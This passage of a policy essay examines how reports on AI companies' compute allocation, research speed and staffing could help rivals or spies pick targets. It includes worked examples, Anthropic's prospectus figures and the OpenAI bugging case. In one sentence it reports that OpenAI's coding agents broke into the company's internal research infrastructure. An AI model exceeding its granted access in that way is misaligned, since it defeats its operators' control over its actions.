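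This addresses the worry that reports would contain trade secrets, but only partly addresses the worry that they would help spies choose targets. In the illustration, one report adds 22.8 to the spy's expected haul, though the only trade secret it contains is the identity of the best project. Data on internal AI use could have a similar effect if detailed enough. Toner's position is easier to defend for general figures, which would add at most a quarter of that 22.8.

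### Combining harmless facts

Villasenor's example involves information that is sensitive by itself, but the mosaic argument extends the concern to facts that seem harmless. David Pozen examined the argument in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, written while he was a law student. According to the definition reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, separate items of little or no use to their possessor can become significant when combined. U.S. agencies have long used this reasoning to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. A later court opinion by Judge Williams describes a 1982 article by FBI director William Webster about Operation Mosaic, an FBI test concerning seemingly innocuous information that the government had released under the act.

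Suppose three published facts each rule out some of the ten projects. A company's efficiency figures rule out five, which raises the spy's expected haul from 8.7 to 14.4. Data on researchers' time, which Chan and colleagues note can show what AI is successfully automating, rules out two more and raises it to 22.0. A job advertisement rules out another, leaving two candidates. The spy has two attempts, so can try both and expect 31.5, as much as if the company had named the project. The advertisement adds 9.5, more than the efficiency figures (5.7) or the time data (7.6), even though it rules out only one project, because the spy has so few candidates left by then. Someone who reviewed the advertisement alone would probably have seen no harm in it.

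Critics mostly accept that information can combine in this way. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) calls the theory uncontroversial as a description but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the U.S. government has made that argument more often since the September 11, 2001, attacks. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An agency can claim that a harmless fact would complete an adversary's picture without identifying the other pieces, and a judge can't check what the adversary already has. Almost any fact might be the missing piece, so agencies could use the same claim to justify withholding anything. Pozen told WNYC Studios that this makes the theory by nature especially prone to abuse, and Pozen's article called on judges to examine such claims more closely. Secrecy researcher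 Charles Davis told the Defense Media Network that the theory's ambiguity lets governments use it to justify secrecy.

An AI company that would rather not report its compute or staffing can likewise always answer that a foreign intelligence service might combine the figures with something else. The company could make this claim testable by showing a regulator, in confidence, which other facts a spy could combine with the new figure, what the spy could conclude and how much the figure would narrow the search. In the example above, it could show that the advertisement reduces three candidates to two. The regulator has little reason to accept the claim if the company can't describe any such combination, and withholding the figure protects nothing if a spy could reach the same conclusion from facts that are already public.

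### Reliable figures and greater effort

A spy must decide how much to trust a report. Companies may exaggerate their progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and a spy who acts on a false report wastes a scarce attempt. An outside audit reduces this uncertainty. In the illustration, the spy's expected haul is 18.8 when the report is right half the time. An audit that raised the report's reliability to 90% would increase the expected haul by about 10, to 29.0, without revealing any new category of information.

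Governments want audits for the same reason, and there is no obvious way to make a published number reliable for a regulator but not for a spy. An auditor can, however, control what the published conclusion is about. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace is more credible than a company's own claim, but at most it helps a spy choose a company. An audited finding about which technique produced the gain would help a thief far more. Deliberate errors would be a poor defense. A report that always pointed to the wrong project would reduce a trusting spy's haul to 6.2, but it would also mislead the government.

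So far the spy has made two attempts whatever the report contains, but a report could also change how hard spies try. Suppose each attempt costs the spy 6. A blind attempt yields 4.35 on average, so a spy who knows nothing is better off not trying. Once a report reveals the best project, an attempt on it yields 30, and the spy makes one. A large published speedup could also prompt an attempt even if it doesn't identify a project, because it suggests that whatever a company is hiding is worth more than outsiders had assumed.

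There is some direct evidence that disclosure attracts attacks. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, studied the annual reports that U.S. companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies that mentioned having trade secrets were more likely to suffer a data breach afterward. According to the American Accounting Association, the study covered about 7,500 companies over nine years, and the chance of a breach was about 30% higher on average, even though the reports customarily left out essential information about the secrets. The increase is relative, so a 2% chance would become 2.6%. Companies with valuable secrets might attract hackers whether or not they mention them, so Ettredge and colleagues also compared similar companies with each other and the same companies over time, among other checks, and the association remained.

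The finding is only partly relevant to the largest AI companies, because everyone already knows they have valuable secrets. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that China would try to steal U.S. companies' AI secrets by several means, according to Defense One (2026). If a state is already trying everything it can against these companies, a published speedup can redirect its effort but can't increase it much. Disclosure may raise the risk more for smaller developers. Ettredge and colleagues found the strongest effect among companies that were young, had few employees or were in more competitive industries. A little-known AI company that reported an unusually large speedup could attract spies who had not previously thought it worth targeting.

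## What compute allocation reveals about research strategy

A company's compute allocation shows which research directions it expects to work, even to someone who learns nothing about its techniques, because a chip used for one direction can't be used for another at the same time. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive, but also suggest that outside researchers start estimating it from public sources. These positions are compatible because outsiders can estimate fairly well from public sources how much computing power a company buys, but only poorly how the company uses it.

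### Five uses of computing power

Pre-training can occupy a large part of a company's chips for weeks or months. If its share of the chips grows, that suggests the company is building a bigger model and still expects larger models to perform better. A shrinking share may mean that the company has found a better use for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, at a time when OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training and was under market pressure to release quickly. That estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

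If a company starts using a larger share of its compute for post-training, it has probably found enough good practice tasks to keep reinforcement learning useful. A rival might want to know what those tasks are.

Experiments are smaller runs that show which ideas are worth trying at full scale. A company that devotes more computing power to them may be exploring several directions, while one that devotes less may have settled on a direction or run short of chips. When internal inference grows, the company has chosen to give its agents and staff chips that could have trained a model or earned money. The remaining computing power serves customers, and its share depends on demand and on how much revenue the company will give up for research.

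These categories overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to produce attempts, which is also inference, and research agents can generate training data or launch experiments. Two companies could put identical work under different headings, so readers could not reliably compare their reports without shared definitions.

### A shift toward research agents

In a hypothetical example, a company's total computing power grows from 100 to 150 units in a year, and the company reports how it divides the total.

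| Use | Share before | Share after | Units before | Units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40% | 25% | 40 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 15% | 20% | 15 | 30 |
| Experiments | 20% | 15% | 20 | 22.5 |
| Internal inference | 10% | 30% | 10 | 45 |
| Customers | 15% | 10% | 15 | 15 |

Internal inference has risen from 10 to 45 units, taking 35 of the 50 new units, while pre-training has fallen from 40 to 37.5. A rival can infer from this that the company is betting on research agents, and may decide to do the same. A spy can also infer that the agents' harness is probably worth more than the latest pre-training recipe. Suppose the company has the ten secret projects from the earlier example, and five of them, including the best, concern agents. The report then adds 5.7 to the spy's expected haul, as much as learning which of two companies has the best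 project.

The percentages would be misleading without the total, which grew by half. The company runs slightly more experiments than before, even though their share of computing power falls from 20% to 15%. Customers lose a third of their share but still get exactly as much computing power.

The company also now uses two units of compute on internal inference, which runs its agents, for every unit it uses on experiments, up from half a unit. Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of compute could limit how much automation speeds up research. This ratio would help show whether agents are getting around that limit by preparing and analyzing experiments more carefully, which a rival would also want to know before buying chips.

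If the company reports only how it splits compute between research and customers, the report shows research's share rising from 85% to 90%. The figures would be the same if the company had put all 50 new units into pre-training and none into agents. The coarser report hides how much compute went to agents from rivals, but also from a government that wants to know whether agents are taking over research.

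### Other reasons for the same shift

Internal inference can grow even if the company has not decided to prioritize agents. One possible cause is a change in how much computing power models need per task. If each task needs half as much as before, the company's 45 units support nine times as much work as the original 10 did, and staff may give agents jobs that previously took too much computing power to be worthwhile. If staff have instead moved to a larger model that needs three times as much per task, the 45 units support only 1.5 times as much work. More efficient inference could also let customers do much more with the same 15 units.

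Pre-training comes in bursts, so the timing of a report matters too. When a large run ends, its chips are free until the next run starts, and agents can use them at short notice. A report covering that interval would show little pre-training and a lot of internal inference even if the company's plans had not changed.

Customer demand can have a similar effect. Companies commit to capacity well in advance, based on sales forecasts. If customers use less than expected, the company may have to pay for the chips anyway, so it loses little by running research agents on them. The compute spent on automated research would then reflect disappointing sales rather than enthusiasm for the research.

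Accidents can also change the figures. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), OpenAI's own coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure in July. The company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and cutting one class of chip allocation by 59%. A rival who saw figures for only those two weeks might have concluded that OpenAI was abandoning reinforcement learning.

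A single comparison between two dates can't separate these causes, but they would leave different traces over a couple of years.

| Explanation | What later quarters would probably show |
|---|---|
| A bet on research agents | Internal inference stays high through new training runs and busy periods for customers |
| Cheaper inference | Jumps when a new model or chip arrives, with less computing power per dollar of sales |
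| A finished training run | Pre-training recovers and internal inference drops back |
| Weak customer demand | Internal inference falls once sales pick up |

Suppose the company's internal inference over five periods is 10, 45, 18, 47 and 20 units. That pattern suggests gaps between training runs. A series of 10, 45, 52, 61 and 75 would be hard to explain without a lasting decision to increase internal inference, although cheaper inference might have prompted that decision. A longer series also gives away more, because rivals could use regular dips in pre-training to work out how long the company's runs last and roughly when to expect its next model.

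### Computing costs in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its planned sale of stock, is the best public record of what one of these companies spends on computing. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second quarter separately, so the first can be calculated by subtraction. In November Anthropic added the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion (*Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, Rubio-Licht, 2026) and computing costs had risen to 58% of revenue (*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Dina, 2026).

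| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (by subtraction) | About $3.3 billion | About $4.7 billion | About 71% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | Nearly $10 billion | $17 billion | 58% |

A rival can see that Anthropic roughly tripled its quarterly compute spending within half a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2023 at $433 million and estimates that OpenAI's has grown more slowly, about threefold a year.

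The reason for the swing from 71% to 48% and back to 58% is much less clear. More research would raise the ratio, but so would lower prices or new capacity added before there was demand for it. In the first half of 2025 these costs were about twice Anthropic's revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company attributes the improvement since then to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already agreed to buy. If so, the ratio has reflected sales more than decisions about research.

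Anthropic's losses are an even worse guide to its research spending. Computing cost less than $10 billion in the third quarter, and revenue more than covered it, so most of that quarter's $23.3 billion net loss must have another cause, although Rubio-Licht attributes most of it to computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an earlier reported loss of $80 billion to an accounting effect, in which the rising value of Anthropic's stock forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares.

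U.S. accounting standards require companies to report their total research and development expense. That total combines computing with salaries and other costs, and companies don't have to separate the cost of a training run from the cost of a month of agent use.

### Commitments to buy more

The prospectus also covers computing power that Anthropic has not yet received. In October the company left the totals in its table of contractual commitments blank, which may be why press estimates varied so much. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, an investor quoted in Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) put the sum at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of November 10 gives the total as $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September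 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's computing deals are firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. The agreements with SpaceX run to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. A rival who treated the two kinds of deal alike would overestimate how much computing power Anthropic is certain to have.

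A rival can use these commitments to estimate how large a model Anthropic might be able to train in 2028, but not whether it will train one. The type of chip Anthropic orders is also only weak evidence of how it will use the chips, because, according to Forlini, it spent years building software to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

The text of the prospectus reveals more about strategy than the commitments do. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. OpenAI has also announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Rivals would therefore learn little about either company from the main inference in the worked example, that a company is betting on research agents. They would still learn how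 large the bet is and whether the company is following its stated plan.

### Filings by suppliers and partners

Anthropic only partly controls what becomes public about its computing. SpaceX, which sells it capacity, published a prospectus on May 20, 2026, five months before Anthropic published its own. Your AI Reference (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says the SpaceX document showed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. The document also disclosed the notice period. In October, Anthropic's filing showed that the payments were heading for $3.1 billion a month, so anyone who compared the two documents could see how quickly its needs had grown.

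Amazon's latest quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Zinner puts the additional financing at up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion. If a later report shows that a step has become available, readers will know that Amazon has delivered a certain amount of capacity, even if neither company announces it.

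Private contracts spread this information further. Epoch AI explains that institutional investors lend the money for much of Anthropic's expansion, and that Broadcom and Google make its future payments more dependable. Lenders will want evidence that Anthropic can pay, so some of them probably see forecasts that the public does not. Suppliers can also observe demand directly. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its computing needs and use this in their own strategies. A report on Anthropic's total computing power would add almost nothing to what these three rivals know, but a foreign intelligence service without their access would learn more from it.

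### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024. It took the company's total spending on research compute from press reports and subtracted its own estimates of what the final training runs for released models cost. The remainder was spending on experiments and other research.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development that year, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, AI-generated training data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other AI companies.

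This division matters for espionage because a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the search and, as Epoch points out, replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. If OpenAI's figures are typical, that fraction could in theory be as low as a tenth. In practice it would be higher, because the competitor would have to adapt the method to its own chips and data, and because some of the $4.5 billion went to research on later models.

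Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic come from reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch treats as its research computing. Its revenue was $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40%, so the direct costs of serving customers were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Research therefore took about 60% of the combined $6.8 billion.

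Anyone who knows a company's total computing costs and its gross margin can repeat this calculation, but the result is very sensitive to errors in the margin. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $9.9 billion in computing costs and $17 billion in revenue. Assuming for illustration that all direct costs are computing, a hypothetical gross margin of 60% would leave about $3.1 billion for research. A margin of 50% would leave about $1.4 billion, less than half as much.

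Estimates for OpenAI's later spending are rougher. Epoch AI cites a projection of $9 billion for research computing in 2025, and separately reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for all computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures imply that research took a little over half of the 2025 total. The physical size of OpenAI's computing resources is easier to establish because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

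Internal inference is the hardest part to estimate from outside. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the growth rate on what researchers' agent use would cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who each used an average of $2,000 a day, the total would be $730 million a year, or about 1.5% of a $50 billion budget. The true cost would be lower because customer prices normally include a profit. But four more monthly doublings would raise the 1.5% share to 23%. At that rate of growth, a rival's or regulator's estimate could be badly out of date within a few months.

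### What securities law lets a company redact

A company that sells stock to the public can't omit material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, just because competitors will also read it. It has more freedom with the contracts it must attach to its filing. Item 601 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules (Regulation S-K) lets a company redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. The company doesn't need permission first, but it must mark each omission with brackets, and the commission's staff can ask for the full text. A price per chip or a detailed delivery schedule might qualify. The minimum that Anthropic owes Google almost certainly would not, because a commitment of that size could determine whether Anthropic stays solvent.

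One company's redactions don't bind its partners. A supplier must decide separately which terms are material to its own investors, as SpaceX did.

A company preparing an initial public offering can submit draft filings to the commission confidentially, and Anthropic did so by early June. This only delays disclosure, because the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

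Companies mostly leave compute allocation out of their securities filings because no securities rule specifically requires them to disclose it. But they must discuss known trends that are likely to have a material effect on their results. If a company moved a third of its chips from paying customers to research agents, it would probably have to explain the effect on revenue, and readers could work out much of the reallocation from that.

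### Questions that only a detailed report would answer

| Question about a company | What public sources show |
|---|---|
| How much computing power does it have, and how fast is this growing? | A good estimate, especially once it files a prospectus |
| Who supplies the capacity, and for how long? | Most of the answer, from both sides of the contracts |
| How much goes to research and how much to customers? | A rough estimate, often late and dependent on leaks to the press |
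| Is it betting on research agents? | Yes for Anthropic and OpenAI, in their own words |
| How large is that bet? | Partial clues, such as OpenAI's figures on agent use |
| Which stage of training is getting more of the chips? | Occasional estimates after a model's release |
| When do its large training runs start and end? | Very little |

Reporting total computing power would therefore add little risk for a company that has already filed a prospectus, but more for a private company whose suppliers have disclosed nothing. Rivals would learn something new about either kind of company from a current breakdown by use, and most of the value would be in the last three rows of the table.

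To judge how far automation has gone, governments need separate figures for internal inference and for experiments. They have less need to know how a company divides training between its stages, though this would greatly interest a rival choosing its own method. In the worked example, the company could combine pre-training and post-training into one figure that falls from 55% to 45%. Rivals would still see the move toward research agents, but not that the company had doubled the computing power it uses for post-training.

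## How disclosure exposes researchers and teams

A company can merge categories in its compute figures to hide its strategy from rivals, but the people who chose the strategy still know it, and so do many of the researchers who carry it out. Some of their knowledge is not recorded anywhere, so it cannot be copied from a server. For example, an experienced researcher may be able to tell from an early result whether an experiment is worth repeating at full scale, but may never have written down how. Even when a secret is also in a file, getting it from someone who knows it may be easier than breaking into a well-defended network. A report that narrows down who holds a secret can therefore help spies choose whom to target, even if it contains nothing about the secret itself.

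An outsider can openly hire a researcher identified through a disclosure, secretly recruit them while they keep their job, or threaten them. These routes differ in legality and in who uses them, so a disclosure that helps with one may be of little use for another.

### Open recruitment

Hiring a rival's researcher is legal and common. Trade secret law still protects the old employer's specific recipes, but this is hard to enforce because a researcher who watched an approach fail at one job is unlikely to propose it at the next.

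AI companies have competed fiercely for these people. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer Meta hired several of the researchers whom OpenAI had listed as "foundational contributors" on its public credits page for o1. The page gave every reader the same short list, though it may not have guided Meta's recruiters, who could have asked almost anyone in the field who had built o1. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started mostly by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI less than a year after the company launched.

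The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. If these reports are right, the Chinese government thinks some Chinese researchers know enough to be worth protecting, even though DeepSeek publishes much of its work.

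### Covert recruitment

An employee secretly recruited by a state can keep supplying new information for years, whereas one hired away by a company brings knowledge that starts to go out of date on the first day. Prosecutors have brought several cases of secret recruitment against technology workers. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes a 2019 case in which the defendants allegedly gave Saudi officials private information from Twitter users' accounts. The department also accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China.

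An outsider can also try to get hired instead of recruiting an employee. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about fake job applicants. A report that shows which teams are growing fastest could help such an applicant decide where to apply, although the company's job advertisements usually show this too.

### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

The most recent U.S. case concerns OpenAI, and its central allegations remain unproven. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had hidden it there about two days earlier and had no authority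 to use the room. It also alleges that meetings there often covered proprietary research and product plans, as well as OpenAI's technical progress, priorities and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan researched which room to target. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the U.S. Attorney's announcement and press reports, describes how he allegedly asked a productivity tool about room sizes, calendars, and where OpenAI's leaders and outside partners held meetings between mid-August and mid-September. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports from the FBI's affidavit that the tool was an AI agent internal to OpenAI. If the allegation is true, he searched for a valuable target using only information that OpenAI had made available to its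 own staff, and a public report would have added nothing to his search.

The alleged link to Saudi Arabia is that a member of its royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture there, prosecutors say (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. By itself this would be ordinary recruitment, and waiting for stock to vest is an ordinary reason to delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) gives his salary as $385,000, plus a $2.2 million profit-sharing package.

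Prosecutors have not said what Alfozan might have wanted with any recordings. He faces only one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, prosecutors don't have to prove that he took a trade secret or acted for a foreign government. His lawyers say there is no evidence of spying and that anyone could work in the room. They also say he booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for his family more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the couple planned to spend his paternity leave there.

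It is also unclear how much was recorded. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the device, Gioino reports. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), these included dozens of recordings made at OpenAI during September, many containing discussions of what "may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The defense replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Both accounts could be accurate, since a recording of a trade secret doesn't show why it was made.

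Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. On November 24, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan had to provide half of the bond and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse told the court, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked to have him returned to custody, with the hearing on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he is complying with his release conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer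 Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was after what people said to each other, which security around files and servers would do little to protect.

### Threats and pressure

Someone who uses threats can target a vulnerable employee who would not willingly help. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of pressure on its staff as well as of fake applicants. Prosecutors have separately charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, whose software armed forces and intelligence agencies use to analyze data. That charge is also an allegation, and stalking is not evidence of an attempt to obtain secrets. But a company can't prevent stalking by securing its offices, because stalkers can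 follow employees home.

People outside intelligence services can also misuse a name. On April 10, 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Local News Matters, federal authorities say he had written a document that advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The alleged motive was opposition to AI, not espionage, and Altman is so well known that no report would make him easier to identify. But if an unknown safety manager's name appeared at the bottom of a report on automated research, the report might be the first public evidence of that person's importance.

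### How figures point to individuals

Most of the proposed reports wouldn't name researchers, but several items in them could help identify individuals. For example, Chan and colleagues include headcounts by team among their metrics, and these could help identify people on small teams.

Suppose a company has 400 researchers, five of whom understand its best technique, and a recruiter has time to approach four people. The table shows the chance that at least one of those four understands the technique.

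| What the recruiter knows about the five | People to choose from | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They work at the company | 400 | 5% |
| They are in a certain division | 100 | 19% |
| They are in a certain group | 20 | 72% |
| They are a certain team | 5 | 100% |

A group of 20 is too small to hide five people, because the recruiter needs only one of them. The chance of reaching one rises most when the recruiter's choice narrows from 100 people to 20, well before the report identifies the team. Most people who are reached would probably still refuse to reveal a secret.

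Averages can expose a person when a team's membership changes. Suppose a team of four uses $2,000 of computing power per researcher per day. A fifth researcher joins, and the average in the next report is $3,600. The team's total has risen from $8,000 to $18,000, so if the others have not changed their habits, the newcomer uses $10,000 a day. This suggests that the company trusts the newcomer with unusually important experiments. If the newcomer announced the move online, a reader can also find out who they are.

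A statistic is much safer to publish for a large group than for a small one. OpenAI's published figure for inference use at the 90th percentile covers its whole research organization and identifies nobody. In a team of ten, the same figure would describe one or two people. Performance measures are even riskier, because a report that one member of a small team produces several times as much as the others effectively identifies someone worth hiring.

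Companies sometimes voluntarily name the people behind a technique. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists its core contributors separately from everyone else and marks the names of those who have since left. This shows readers who probably knows the most about the method, and which of them no longer work there. DeepSeek had already published much of the method, so the names were less useful to a spy than if it had kept the method secret. Crediting an undisclosed technique to a team of five is more dangerous, because a spy can learn more only from the company's systems or from those five people.

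### Fewer researchers who each know more

Automation could make each remaining researcher a more valuable target. Suppose a secret training method has ten parts. Before automation, 40 people work on it and each knows one part, so a spy needs information from at least ten of them. After automation, eight people direct AI agents that do the rest of the work, and each person knows five parts. Two people who know different parts could now reveal the whole method. Anyone who read that the team had shrunk from 40 to eight while its output grew could estimate roughly how important each person had become.

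The people who remain may also control more. An engineer who directs many agents may need permission to read code and results from across the company, and so may the agents. The Alfozan case shows this problem on a small scale. According to the affidavit, an ordinary engineer could ask one internal agent about rooms and meetings throughout the company, where he once would have had to search several places or ask colleagues who might have wondered why.

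There is also a reasonable argument that automation makes individual researchers less valuable targets. Researchers have to explain a task to an agent before it can do it, and their instructions are logged along with the agent's attempts and mistakes. Knowledge that used to be only in someone's head is then on file, so the company loses less when staff leave, and a spy might prefer copying the logs to recruiting anyone. Logs also make misuse easier to trace. Much of the evidence against Alfozan consists of camera footage and records of what he allegedly asked AI systems, though it isn't known whether any of those questions raised an alarm at the time.

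How much knowledge has moved from people into logs probably depends on the kind of work. Logs may increasingly hold the details of how to run experiments, but OpenAI's agents still do little high-level planning, so people probably make most of the decisions about what to try. Those decisions are a large part of what a rival would want to know, and fewer and fewer people may be making them.

An employee can be worth recruiting for what they know or for the data they can access. Someone with access to all the logs doesn't have to remember or understand what is in them. Companies can reduce the risk from access by requiring several people to approve it, so that one bribed or frightened employee isn't enough to get the data, although this doesn't protect what the employee already knows. Anthropic requires such approval for its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026),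 which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

### What a report adds to public profiles

A recruiter can learn a lot about AI researchers without any report on automation. Many researchers list their employers and past projects on LinkedIn, and their names appear on papers, conference programs and credits pages. Recruiters at rival companies can also ask the people they have already hired. What recruiters already know reduces what a report can add. In the example of the 400 researchers, public profiles might already narrow the choice to the right group of 20. A report that identified the right five would then raise the recruiter's chance from 72% to 100%. Without the profiles, the report would raise it from 5% to 100%.

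But profiles show who is experienced much better than they show who matters now. They are often out of date, and many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same vague title, "member of technical staff". Author lists have also become less informative because companies publish fewer of their best methods. A report could fill these gaps by showing which group produced a recent gain or suddenly received much more computing power.

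A report therefore exposes people mostly when it links them to current work. A recruiter would learn almost nothing from the total number of researchers at a company. Most of the riskier items could be reported in a safer form that would still be useful to readers.

| Item | Who is exposed | Safer public form |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount by small team | Members of teams that are growing or unusually important | Headcount by broad division, with a minimum size |
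| Compute or output per researcher | The most trusted or productive people | Medians and ranges for the whole research organization |
| Technique credited to a small team | Everyone on the team | Credit to the company or a large division |
| Name of the officer responsible | The officer, and perhaps the officer's family | A role title, with the name in a confidential copy |

The right minimum team size depends on how many people in the group know the secret. In the example, a minimum of 20 would leave the recruiter a 72% chance of success, and even a minimum of 100 would leave 19%. The company also has to make sure that readers can't combine the division figures with other published figures to identify a smaller team. If one table gives a division's headcount as 100 and another covers 95 of the same people, a reader can subtract and find the team of five that the company meant to hide.

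Publishing a role title instead of a name protects a person's identity only if several people could hold that role. Anyone can look up a company's chief scientist, so "a senior research manager" is a better title to publish. A regulator that needs to hold someone accountable can still receive the name in confidence. Publishing only the title would most help protect people who are not already public figures. The public would lose little, since most readers only want to know whether a qualified person checked the report.

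Credit for techniques is harder to handle because researchers benefit from it. A published contribution helps them find their next job, and some would resent a rule that hid their work. Even if a company leaves the team of five out of its report, all five may describe the project on their own profiles.

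## Government stores of company reports as targets

If a company gives the name of its responsible officer, or a confidential figure on compute or research speed, to a regulator instead of publishing it, a spy has a second place to look for it. The spy may find reports from the company's competitors there too. How much the spy could gain depends on what the law requires companies to file, how well the agency guards it, and who else can lawfully get a copy.

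### Who reports to whom

| Law or bill | Recipient | What companies file | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models; serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Serious incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
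| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | Safety frameworks, model reports and serious incidents; technical documentation on request | Duties apply since August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Reporting under the Defense Production Act | U.S. Department of Commerce | Safety test results and information on training and security | Began in January 2024; the order behind it ended in January 2025 |
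| FRONTIER Act | U.S. Department of Commerce | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours | Introduced in July 2026; in committee in September |
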